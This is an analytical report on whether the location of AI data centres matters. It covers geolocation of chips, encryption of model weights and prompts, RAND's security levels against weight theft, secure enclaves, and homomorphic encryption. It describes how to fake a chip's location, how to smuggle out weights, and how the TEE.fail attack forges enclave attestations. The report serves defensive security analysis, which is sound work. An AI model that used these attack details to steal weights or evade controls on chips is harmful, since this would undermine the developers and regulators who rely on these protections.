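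A determined cheat can add delays to disguise a machine's location. In a 2010 experiment described by IAPS, this shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A cheat can also make a chip look closer than it is by using a private cable that avoids the usual detours and congestion, because many systems estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of the physical limit. Systems could rule this out by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, but chips that are where their owners say they are would then have to respond faster to prove that they are within a given distance. IAPS thinks they might fail more than half the time. A cheat could also take over a landmark.

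Borders are a particular problem for this method. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland. In IAPS's example, the owner of a chip in Kaliningrad could add a little delay to make the result fit either city. The method can place a chip somewhere around the southern Baltic, but applying a law requires knowing which country the chip is in.

Even so, the method is cheap enough to be useful for enforcing American export rules on chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the software on the chips would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would be enough for good accuracy. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's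 H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own for the newer Blackwell generation. Avellar and Grunewald note that the check works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot find one that is still in a crate.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared timing checks with alternatives, including satellite positioning and video inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only timing checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. Feldgoise still called the limitations of timing checks serious and recommended inspections as a supplement.

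These checks help regulators, and customers who rent a whole machine, more than they help the French hospital, which never contacts the chip directly. The hospital sees only how long the model takes to begin its answer, and a wait of more than 200 milliseconds is compatible with a data centre anywhere on Earth. If the wait is 350 milliseconds, the hospital cannot tell whether its prompt went to Stockholm or Sydney, so it still has to trust the provider about the location.

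## Encrypting weights and prompts in storage and in transit

The hospital would have less reason to care whether its prompt ran in Stockholm or Sydney if nobody at the site could read it. Step 1 of the argument relies on encryption to prevent people at the site from reading the prompt, and how much protection it gives depends on who holds the keys.

### Locking a stored model

A cipher uses a key, which is a long random number, to scramble and unscramble data. AES, the standard cipher for stored data, has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys in its 256-bit version, so nobody can try them all. An attacker will instead look for the key or for a machine that is using it.

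Cloud companies use two layers of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. Following the procedure in AWS's *Generate data keys*, a developer would store and load a model like this:

1. The developer's software asks the cloud's key service for a data key. The service returns one readable copy and one copy that it has encrypted with the master key.
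2. The software encrypts the weights with the readable copy, then deletes that copy from memory.
3. It stores the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key side by side. A thief who steals the disk gets both but cannot open either.
4. When a server needs to load the model, it sends the encrypted data key to the key service. If the server has permission, the service decrypts the data key and sends it back.
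5. The server decrypts the weights into its memory and deletes the readable data key again.

The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does the encrypting and decrypting itself. The module handles only short keys, not the weights themselves. A company could encrypt the master key too, but AWS notes that one key must eventually remain in plaintext. Envelope encryption therefore lets a company protect the huge file of weights by guarding a 32-byte key.

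A developer can keep the host country from reading its disks by storing the 32-byte master key in a different country from the weights. Whoever controls that key can also stop the servers at the site from reloading the model after a restart.

### Locking a connection

The hospital and its provider need a shared key too, but must agree on it over a line that others may be tapping. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, does this with arithmetic that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. In the classic version, both sides know a public prime number *p* and base *g*. The hospital's computer picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*. The server picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder for *gᵇ*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder after dividing by *p*, so both get the remainder for *gᵃᵇ*.

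With *p* = 23, *g* = 5 and the secrets 6 and 15, the two sides send each other 8 and 19, and both arrive at 2. Real connections use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent method based on elliptic curves, so an eavesdropper who sees both messages cannot feasibly work out the secrets. The two sides derive their encryption keys from the shared number and discard them when the connection ends.

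The hospital can't tell from this arithmetic who is at the other end. An intruder in the middle could agree on one key with the hospital and another with the provider, then read everything while passing it along. To prevent this, the server presents a certificate and signs the exchange with the matching private key. In the certificate, an organisation that the hospital's software trusts vouches for the server's identity.

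Encryption in transit ends at the machine at the other end of each connection, so the hospital's prompt becomes readable in Paris and again in Stockholm. People tapping either cable can still measure how much data passes.

### Why the chip needs readable numbers

A language model works by multiplying its weights by numbers that represent the prompt and adding up the results. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and the input is 4, so the product is 2. AES encryption might turn the 0.5 into bits that a chip would read as 7,193. Multiplying that by 4 gives 28,772, which decrypts to a meaningless number instead of 2. Cipher designers remove any relationship between the encrypted numbers and the originals because an attacker could exploit it.

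An ordinary chip needs the decrypted weights and prompt to run a model. The prompt has to be readable only for the seconds it takes to answer, unless the provider keeps a copy. The weights stay readable for as long as the model is loaded, which may be weeks, because the chip uses them for every token. Secure enclaves and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data, are meant to protect data during this period.

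A developer that rents chips abroad has to supply its weights in usable form to a machine that someone else runs, just as the hospital does with its prompts, even though both are secret.

### Who holds the master key

For stored data, the choice of keyholder determines which parties the encryption keeps out.

| Who holds the master key | Who cannot read the stored data | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
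| The provider | Burglars, and the host country if the key is elsewhere | The provider, and any government that can compel it |
| The customer, through the provider's key service | The same people, and everyone once the customer withdraws the key | The provider's software, while it has the customer's permission |
| A third party in the user country | The provider, until the third party unlocks a data key | Anyone for whom the third party unlocks one |
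| The customer alone | Everyone else | The customer, unless it loses the key |

Companies may call either arrangement with a customer's key "customer-managed", though the two differ a great deal. AWS lets customers import their own key material, but it then keeps the key in its own hardware module, and its service uses the key. A customer who wants to prevent AWS from reading the data must encrypt it before uploading it. AWS offers software for this, and warns that customers are then responsible for protecting their keys and not losing them.

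The same software can encrypt a data key under several master keys. The hospital and a French trustee could each hold one, so that losing one key would not destroy the records. But either key could decrypt the records on its own, so a thief or a court could target either keyholder.

A trustee in France can refuse to unlock the data key for a file stored abroad, or demand a reason first. This gives France some control over the file, but that control ends once the trustee unlocks the key for the provider's server, because the server can then read the file.

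Nadella's claim that encryption and locally held keys can secure sovereignty is therefore right about backups but wrong about ordinary inference. A customer who withholds the key can store data anywhere in the world but cannot have a model process it there. A locally held master key also doesn't apply to a new prompt, which arrives over a connection whose keys the provider's server already has.

### The same line in European law

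European regulators reached this conclusion before chatbots were common. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that companies sending personal data to countries with weaker protection must add effective safeguards or stop. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data protection authorities, then explained which safeguards would count, working through seven cases in the final version of its Recommendations 01/2020 (EDPB, 2021).

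The EDPB accepted storing encrypted data abroad, for example as backups, under strict conditions. The exporter must encrypt the data before sending it, with a cipher strong enough to resist the foreign government for as long as the data must stay secret. Only the exporter, or someone it trusts in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection, may hold the keys. The EDPB also accepted encryption in transit as protection against governments that tap cables. It warned that a government could store encrypted data until it can decrypt it, particularly if the encryption relies on public-key methods, which TLS uses to agree on keys. This risk matters for hospitals, whose records may need to stay secret for decades.

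When a cloud provider needs readable data to do its job, and the destination country's authorities have excessive powers that apply to the transfer in practice, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" to protect the data. Encrypting the data in storage and in transit is not enough if the provider holds the keys. The EDPB did not rule out that new technology might change this.

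The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) had objected that an earlier draft of the rules would make some transfers impossible, because a foreign subsidiary cannot process data that it cannot access. DIGITALEUROPE was objecting to the legal consequences and took the EDPB's technical point for granted.

The recommendations still leave the hospital one way to use a model in such a country. It could replace names and other identifying details with codes, keep the list of codes in France, and send the rest in readable form. The EDPB accepts this if nobody abroad could work out who the patients are, even by combining the data with other information. This condition is hard to meet with medical notes, because a rare disease and a date of admission may be enough to identify someone.

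In July 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies that join a new data privacy framework protect personal data adequately, so transfers to them no longer needed these extra safeguards. The decision relied on changes to American surveillance rules, not on any new way of processing encrypted data.

### Thirteen minutes to copy a model

Model weights are larger than most secrets, but a fast network link can still move them in minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits per second (10 Gbit/s) can move it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. RAND, an American research organisation, noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that some frontier models were already at least that large, and that models still perform decently with their weights cut to 4 bits each, which would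 halve the time.

A developer can therefore send the model to a new site in Abu Dhabi in 13 minutes, although the building, power supply and chips take years to put in place. This supports the claim that siting is a matter of logistics, but a thief with access to the same link could copy the model just as quickly.

Weights are easier to protect than most secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte. Ideas about how to build a model are harder to guard because they can leak through what RAND calls low-bandwidth channels, such as a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

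The defender can exploit the size of the weights by capping how much data leaves the site. These are the times needed to get 1 TB out under various limits, some of them taken from RAND's proposals:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| A 10 Gbit/s link with no cap | 13 minutes |
| The text of 100,000 tokens per second | 29 days |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers, all colluding | 20 months |
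| 5% of the weights' size per year | 20 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years |

The limit of 100,000 tokens per second represents a site that serves the public. At about four bytes of text per token, the site has to send out 400 kilobytes per second. A thief who replaced every answer with pieces of the weights would need 29 days to send them all out, and customers would complain at once. If the thief hid the weights in 1% of the traffic, it would take about eight years. Even a loose cap on outgoing data, set at the site's normal traffic, would therefore help a great deal.

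RAND's suggested cap of 5% a year is much tighter. For a 1 TB model, it allows about 400 tokens per second, enough to serve nine or ten users at a time at the speed Cisco lists for Claude Opus 4.6. RAND suggests applying the cap to each isolated installation, which might be one server or a whole data centre. The cap would suit a research laboratory but would be far too low for a large public service run as one installation. This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

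Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a preliminary version of such caps. The company expected to lower the limits over time until thieves would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. Staff who need access to the weights must also give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and explicitly excluded state programmes that single out the company. A government worried about where to put a data centre is likely to be worried about those programmes.

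A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the data centre, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 1 TB.

### More sites, more copies

Each site needs its own copy of the weights, and each new version of the model must be sent to every site. A developer with ten sites and monthly updates makes 120 authorised transfers a year. Each one sends a terabyte and legitimately exceeds the cap, so an extra transfer looks less suspicious. RAND recommended that several people, including a senior executive, approve every full copy and fix the number of copies in advance.

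If each site had a 1% chance of having its copy of the weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.6% with ten sites and 26% with thirty. Real sites share software, so one flaw could expose all of them. They are also not equally well guarded, and a thief needs only one copy and will prefer the site with the weakest protection. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls, but their compliance still has to be checked.

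Developers also regularly save copies of the unfinished model during training, so that a fault doesn't waste months of work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that these copies, called checkpoints, are portable, and that existing security standards do not adequately cover the systems that store them.

### RAND's routes and levels

RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, tampering with suppliers' products, entering the building, and bribing or threatening staff. RAND had evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

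Encryption in storage and in transit defeats only a few of the attacks on RAND's list, such as tapping a cable or stealing a disk. Most of the others work by taking over a machine or a person with permission to decrypt. Some, such as armed break-ins and military takeover, also depend on location. RAND warned that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil.

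The report also defined five security levels, according to the attackers that each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Stronger encryption, with keys in a key management system |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few storage sites, and tools that let staff use weights without copying them |
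| 4 | Leading state hackers in most of their operations | Isolated storage, hardware caps on outgoing data, encryption in use |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A fully isolated network, or special hardware that can run the model but cannot output its weights |

Level 2, which is meant to stop opportunists, already includes almost all the encryption that step 1 relies on. Protection against a determined government requires levels 3 to 5. Some of RAND's experts thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible in 2024.

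### Data centres since then

IAPS interviewed or consulted 21 experts and found that AI data centres were not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. It expected power shortages and slow permits to push many of them outside the West, where they would be especially vulnerable. It singled out three neglected threats: reading secrets from a chip's electromagnetic emissions or power use, tampering with equipment before installation, and smuggling out weights. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a separate report that reached a similar conclusion about existing data centres and AI laboratories.

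IAPS mainly recommended a security standard specifically for AI data centres, which governments could require for exports and public contracts. A home country could also use it to decide which foreign sites may hold a model. IAPS also wanted governments to fund research, share information about break-ins with companies, and move the supply of key components out of China. It urged quick action because building in security from the start is easier and cheaper than adding it later.

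The United States has begun work on a standard. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST (2026) also scheduled a workshop for that month, with talks on standards for RAND's levels 3 and 5 on the agenda.

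RAND has also become more optimistic about level 5. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes sites that could be built with proven technology. They would have strict internal partitions, links that physically carry data in only one direction, limited connections to the outside world and fixed software, and few people would be allowed in. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use.

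## Protecting weights and prompts while the chip is using them

A developer would need fewer guards and data caps if a thief who took over the server couldn't read anything on it. Secure enclaves and homomorphic encryption both aim to achieve this, and the argument that location doesn't matter holds only if at least one of them works against people at the site. Enclaves are efficient enough to use now, but researchers showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can defeat them. Homomorphic encryption doesn't share that weakness, but it is still thousands of times too slow for a chatbot.

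### Checking a machine in another country

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read every program's memory, and whoever administers the server controls the operating system. A processor with secure enclaves encrypts each enclave's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and it blocks the operating system from reading that memory. It also disables the debugging tools engineers use to watch a program run. An enclave may hold one program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

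A developer in San Francisco can't tell from this whether a machine in Stockholm has an enclave at all, or what software is in it. Attestation gives the developer a statement signed by the hardware, so it doesn't have to take the administrator's word. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, describes how a model gets into an enclave:

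1. As the enclave starts, the hardware measures the software in it by computing a hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that the chip's maker has certified. The signed statement also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
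3. The enclave sends the statement to the key service that guards the weights. The service checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker and that the hash matches software that the developer has approved.
4. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the data key for the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over. Staff in Stockholm can copy this message but can't open it.
5. The enclave decrypts the data key, and then the weights, inside its protected memory.

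With ordinary envelope encryption, the key service gives the data key to any server that has permission, and an administrator who controls the server can copy the key from it. With attestation, the service releases the key only to particular software running on genuine hardware. Attestation can also protect prompts. The hospital's software checks the attestation statement and encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key, so nobody can read it in Paris or on the cable to Stockholm.

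The processor still has to pass the data to the AI chips, which are separate devices with their own memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 was the only AI chip then offering enclaves on a large scale. The H100 encrypts its traffic with the processor, but not its own memory or the direct links between chips. This is a serious gap for a frontier model, because a terabyte of weights would fill at least thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and those chips would exchange data over the unencrypted links. Nvidia added both kinds of encryption in its next generation of chips, Blackwell.

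### Hiding the prompt or hiding the weights

An enclave can hide the developer's weights from the company that runs the machines, or hide the user's prompts and answers from everyone else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent goals that need separate designs.

Suppose the hospital's provider keeps its weights in an enclave in Stockholm but decrypts prompts on an ordinary server in Paris. The enclave prevents staff in Stockholm from reading the weights, but the provider can still read every prompt on the Paris server. A hospital whose provider advertises enclaves should ask where its encrypted connection ends.

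The software inside the enclave can read both the prompts and the weights, so someone also has to check it. If the developer builds it, the hospital can't be sure that it doesn't save prompts. If the cloud company builds it, the developer can't be sure that it doesn't copy out the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that everyone who compiles the code gets an identical file with the same hash. The hospital, or an agency it trusts, could then inspect the code, compile it and check that the hash matches the one in the attestation. Publishing the code needn't expose the model, because the software only loads and runs weights that arrive separately.

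As with stored data, a cloud company that runs the key service could decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could do the same by editing a policy. RAND's two highest security levels require the enclave itself to generate and keep the key. When someone finds a flaw in the enclave software, the developer must also withdraw its approval of the old version. Otherwise an attacker can load that version and exploit the flaw.

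Even with a perfect enclave, the operator could shut down a model it can't read. Hiding prompts from everyone also makes rules harder to enforce, because neither the developer nor a government could check prompts for misuse unless the check ran inside the enclave.

### What enclaves cost

Encryption takes time, and early reports of the slowdown vary widely. Chrapek and colleagues rented one H100 from Microsoft's cloud and ran Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with and without the enclave. With it, the model generated 4–8% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown shrank as the chip handled longer prompts and more requests at once.

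In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown for the same kind of chip on Google's cloud. When they sent requests at a fixed rate, throughput fell 15% for Mistral 7B and 17% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed.) The first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive, respectively. They advise companies to start by reserving 15–25% more capacity.

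If the same percentage applied to a model that normally takes 1.6 seconds to start answering, the enclave would add about 0.35 seconds. That is three times the delay of sending the request from London to Abu Dhabi and back.

Software settings may explain much of the disagreement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, changing only whether the enclave was on. The enclave reduced inference throughput by about 1–3% with tuned software and 30–40% with stock settings. It reduced training throughput by 10–13%, because the chips exchange far more data during training and have to encrypt all of it.

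Most of the avoidable slowdown came from how the processor sends instructions to the chip. Each instruction normally takes about 3 microseconds to submit, and encryption adds about 12. A test program that submitted 181 instructions at every step took 2.4 times as long inside the enclave. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions into one submission, the slowdown fell to 4%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, an enclave company, and they measured speed, not security. Their controlled comparison is still good evidence that a well-run service can use enclaves with little slowdown. At 1–3%, an enclave would cost less than the 10% that Anthropic and Mistral charge to keep inference in a chosen region. If the protection were sound, the hospital could hide its prompts for less than it would pay to keep them in Europe.

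### What TEE.fail showed

The protection is weaker against someone at the site itself. An enclave is also called a trusted execution environment, or TEE, and in October 2025 American researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they observed the encrypted memory traffic of current servers with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier researchers had put the cost at around $170,000.

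Researchers extracted the secret key that authenticates an Intel machine's attestations, even though the machine had the highest trust rating. They could then falsely attest that any software they chose was running in a genuine enclave. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI work with no protection, and they extracted signing keys from a program inside an enclave on AMD's newest server processors.

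The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The company that runs the data centre has both, whereas a remote hacker lacks the physical access and a burglar usually lacks control of the operating system. Accounts of how long the attack takes range from three minutes (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*) to about fifteen. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using it outside research.

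A forged attestation would defeat the five steps above at the third step. The key service would receive a valid signature and an approved hash, so it would send the attacker the key for the weights. In the same way, a hospital's software would send the attacker a prompt.

The attacker might not need to enter the developer's data centre. Once Chuang and colleagues had a signing key, they could sign forged statements on any processor. If the key service accepted any genuine Intel chip, a thief could therefore buy a server, extract its signing key at home and pose as an enclave in Stockholm. A developer can prevent this by having the service accept only specific, listed chips. The thief would then have to open one of the listed machines, which is easiest for people who already work at the site.

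The chip makers don't dispute any of this. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for a fix because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of its enclaves. Intel takes the same position on three generations of its server processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel (2025) said in a related notice that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access, and that customers should understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

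Chip makers expect the operator to guard the machines, which is reasonable if the customer fears hackers, other tenants of the same server or a remote administrator. But an American developer who rents chips abroad may want an enclave because it doesn't trust the operator or the host government. Enclaves are weakest against whoever controls the building, so they fail against the people who make the data centre's location a risk.

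It is difficult to secretly attach equipment to a live server in a large cloud company's data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by a developer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves, describes Google's armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An intruder would have to get the equipment past all of them. Even an operator that wanted to cheat would need several employees to keep quiet. Guards offer less protection if they work for the attacker, or if the host government orders them to step aside.

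Smaller companies often rent space in shared buildings. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in Lawfare that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same data centres, where someone could walk in and plant a device or alter hardware. The enclave was supposed to protect tenants from such tampering by their neighbours.

### Fixes that depend on location

Chip makers can often correct flaws in enclaves by updating the processor's built-in software, known as microcode, but they can't correct this one that way. When Intel moved enclaves from personal computers to servers, it gave up some of the stronger encryption to raise the amount of memory they could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out a microcode fix for current processors, and they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

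Some newer Intel processors have an optional mode that detects tampering with memory. Intel recommends it against Battering RAM, a related attack that redirects the processor's reads and writes. The mode doesn't stop an attacker who only watches memory traffic, as in the TEE.fail attack.

The main response has been to check where the machine is and who controls it. An ordinary Intel attestation covers the chip and its software but not the building. The Ritual developer could run the firmware that Google publishes for its enclaves on a machine in a basement and get an attestation that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature, which shows that Microsoft controls the machine.

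Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets any operator add such a signature. The operator would sign a statement that it controls a particular chip, and the customer would check this along with the attestation. When the review appeared in 2026, Intel had not yet released the tools for it, and AMD had announced nothing similar. A separate alliance, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a provider has particular chips in its possession. It plans to add cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but so far relies on these visits.

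According to the review, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted which operators could join or began to, instead of admitting anyone with a valid attestation. These networks had chosen enclaves so that they wouldn't have to care who owned a machine or where it was, but they now check both ownership and location.

Timing checks like those Alpay and Alpay tested could help, but only a little. A circle with a radius of 79 km can show that a chip is near Stockholm, but not whether it is in a guarded hall or a garage across the street.

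Amazon's Nitro system lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide. Amazon therefore signs the attestation itself, so customers at least know which company they have to trust. But the system offers no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access.

### The chip maker's signature

Enclaves also require the user to trust one more company, the chip's maker, because every attestation depends on its signature. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California. If the French hospital uses an enclave in Sweden, it relies on American companies to certify that the enclave is real, even if a European company owns the building and the model.

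The maker's signature can fail by accident. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in February 2025 in how AMD's processors checked signatures on microcode. Someone could have loaded malicious microcode beneath an AMD enclave, where the customer's software could not have detected it.

A government might also try to force the chip maker to help it break the chip's protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys behind their chips' identities, and that a secret legal order could force them to disclose keys for particular machines. It describes this as speculative. The government would also need the cloud operator to intercept the customer's encrypted traffic. If an American cloud company ran Intel chips in Stockholm, both the chip maker and the cloud operator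 would be within the US government's legal reach, even if Sweden objected.

Even an imperfect enclave makes such an order harder to carry out than it would be if an administrator could simply copy the data. The review quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's enclaves before moving to Apple, as saying the purpose is to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". Glaze also thinks a cloud company would hesitate to steal from its customers, since one whistleblower could destroy the business. That is a good reason for an ordinary company to use enclaves, but a foreign ministry might want more assurance than a supplier's fear of bad publicity.

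The user country can't easily avoid the problem by choosing another supplier. If it bought Chinese chips, it would have to trust China instead of the United States. To certify its own enclaves, it would need its own chip designs and signing keys, and it would have to persuade foreign developers to trust those chips with their weights.

### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip, because the chip would compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Multiplying numbers encrypted with AES gives nonsense, but some ciphers preserve arithmetic. RSA, an older cipher, preserves multiplication. In a toy version, the user encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. The server multiplies 8 by 31 to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The user decrypts 17 by raising it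 to the seventh power and again taking the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 8, the product of 2 and 4, though the server never saw either of those numbers.

A language model needs addition as well as multiplication. Most recent work on language models uses CKKS, which handles both and packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block. CKKS can't directly calculate functions such as exponentials, so engineers replace them with approximations built from sums and products. The server can perform only a limited number of multiplications in a row on each block before it has to refresh the block in a slow operation called bootstrapping.

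Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, cut the time for Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to 1.61 minutes per token on one Nvidia A100. To get this figure, they timed the parts of the model and added up the results. The approximations hardly affected accuracy. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the approximated model scored 71.6% and the original 71.3%.

Kanpak and Unat (2026) point out in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* that Cachemir doesn't choose the next token under encryption. For every token in the answer, the user's computer would have to decrypt the result, pick the token, encrypt it and send it back. Kanpak and Unat built a system that runs the whole loop on the server, which picks each token without learning which one it picked. The user can send the prompt, go offline and collect the answer later.

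They ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, on one H100. It took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds for each token, down from 4,715 seconds per token before their improvements. Bootstrapping still takes nearly three-quarters of the 544 seconds, because each token needs 1,072 refreshes at 0.37 seconds each. For Llama 3 8B with a context of only 32 tokens, they projected 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token.

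This table compares these times with an ordinary service that generates 50 tokens a second.

| What runs under encryption | Time per token | Times slower | Time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary inference) | 0.02 seconds | 1 | 10 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B, with the user's computer choosing tokens | 97 seconds | 4,800 | 13 hours |
| GPT-2 small, with the server choosing tokens | 544 seconds | 27,200 | 3 days, plus 77 minutes for the prompt |
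| Llama 3 8B, with the server choosing tokens (projected, bootstrapping only) | 26 minutes | 79,000 | 9 days |

The comparison understates the slowdown for GPT-2 small, which would normally run much faster than 50 tokens a second. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed the processing of the prompt instead. Their open-source system, THEMIS, took 366 seconds on one H100 to run a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, so a user would wait about six minutes for the answer to begin. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware.

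At Cachemir's speed, a site would need almost ten million A100s to serve 100,000 tokens per second from even a small model. If researchers doubled the speed every year, they would need about twelve years to reach 50 tokens per second. They have sometimes improved it much faster, but developers also keep making models larger. For now, homomorphic encryption might suit a hospital that wanted a yes-or-no answer from a small model overnight.

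A faster version would still protect only the user's prompt. In all three systems the server holds the weights in readable form, and Fan and colleagues explicitly leave them unprotected. A hospital could hide its prompt from the host country, the operator, the developer and the chip maker, but the developer's weights would be as exposed in Stockholm as they are today. Encrypting the weights too would make the calculation even slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

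All three systems also assume that the server follows instructions. The encryption stops a curious operator from reading the prompt, but it doesn't prove that the operator ran the right model.

### Guarding the site itself

For models that a government can't risk losing, RAND would protect the whole data centre instead of relying on the chip. Its August 2026 report describes secure inference data centres designed for security level 5 that would protect prompts, answers and the model's underlying algorithms as well as its weights.

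Engineers would assume that some parts will fail and divide the system into sections, so that a break-in at the section that receives prompts wouldn't reach the one that holds the weights. One-way links, called data diodes, would connect the sections. An intruder who got in through an incoming link could not use it to send anything out.

RAND also wants engineers to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a component does what its specification requires and nothing else. Proofs are easier for simple components, so the design includes only the hardware and software needed for inference. A general-purpose server has many features that a model doesn't need and that an attacker can exploit.

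These choices make the site awkward to use. Limited connectivity would suit an analyst who sends a question and waits for an answer better than an agent that browses the web or looks up hundreds of records in a hospital's database. Fixed software makes it hard to introduce a new version of the model every month. Restricted physical access would slow repairs to the broken machines that a large data centre always has.

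RAND urges governments and companies to begin detailed designs and prototypes. Only an owner that controls the grounds can enforce the strict limits on who may enter. The American government could do so on a military base at home, but a company renting a hall abroad would depend on the landlord and the host country's police to keep people out.

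## Which governments can demand the data

The host country's police protect a data centre from intruders, but they can also enter it with a warrant. Other governments might want the data too, and they may not need to send anyone to the building to get it.

### Territory and nationality

A government needs a legal ground, called jurisdiction, to give orders about a data centre. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it give orders to its own citizens and companies wherever they act. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) call the company that runs a data centre a "jurisdictional hook", because the company gives its home government a way to claim authority over machines abroad.

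Suppose the French hospital's American provider rents space in a Stockholm building run by a British company. Four governments then have a claim.

| Government | Why it has a claim | Whom it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | The machines are in Stockholm | Anyone at the site |
| United States | The provider is American | The provider's head office |
| Britain | The building's operator is British | The operator, which may have no access to the data |
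| France | The hospital and the provider's Paris server are in France | The hospital, and the provider's French staff |

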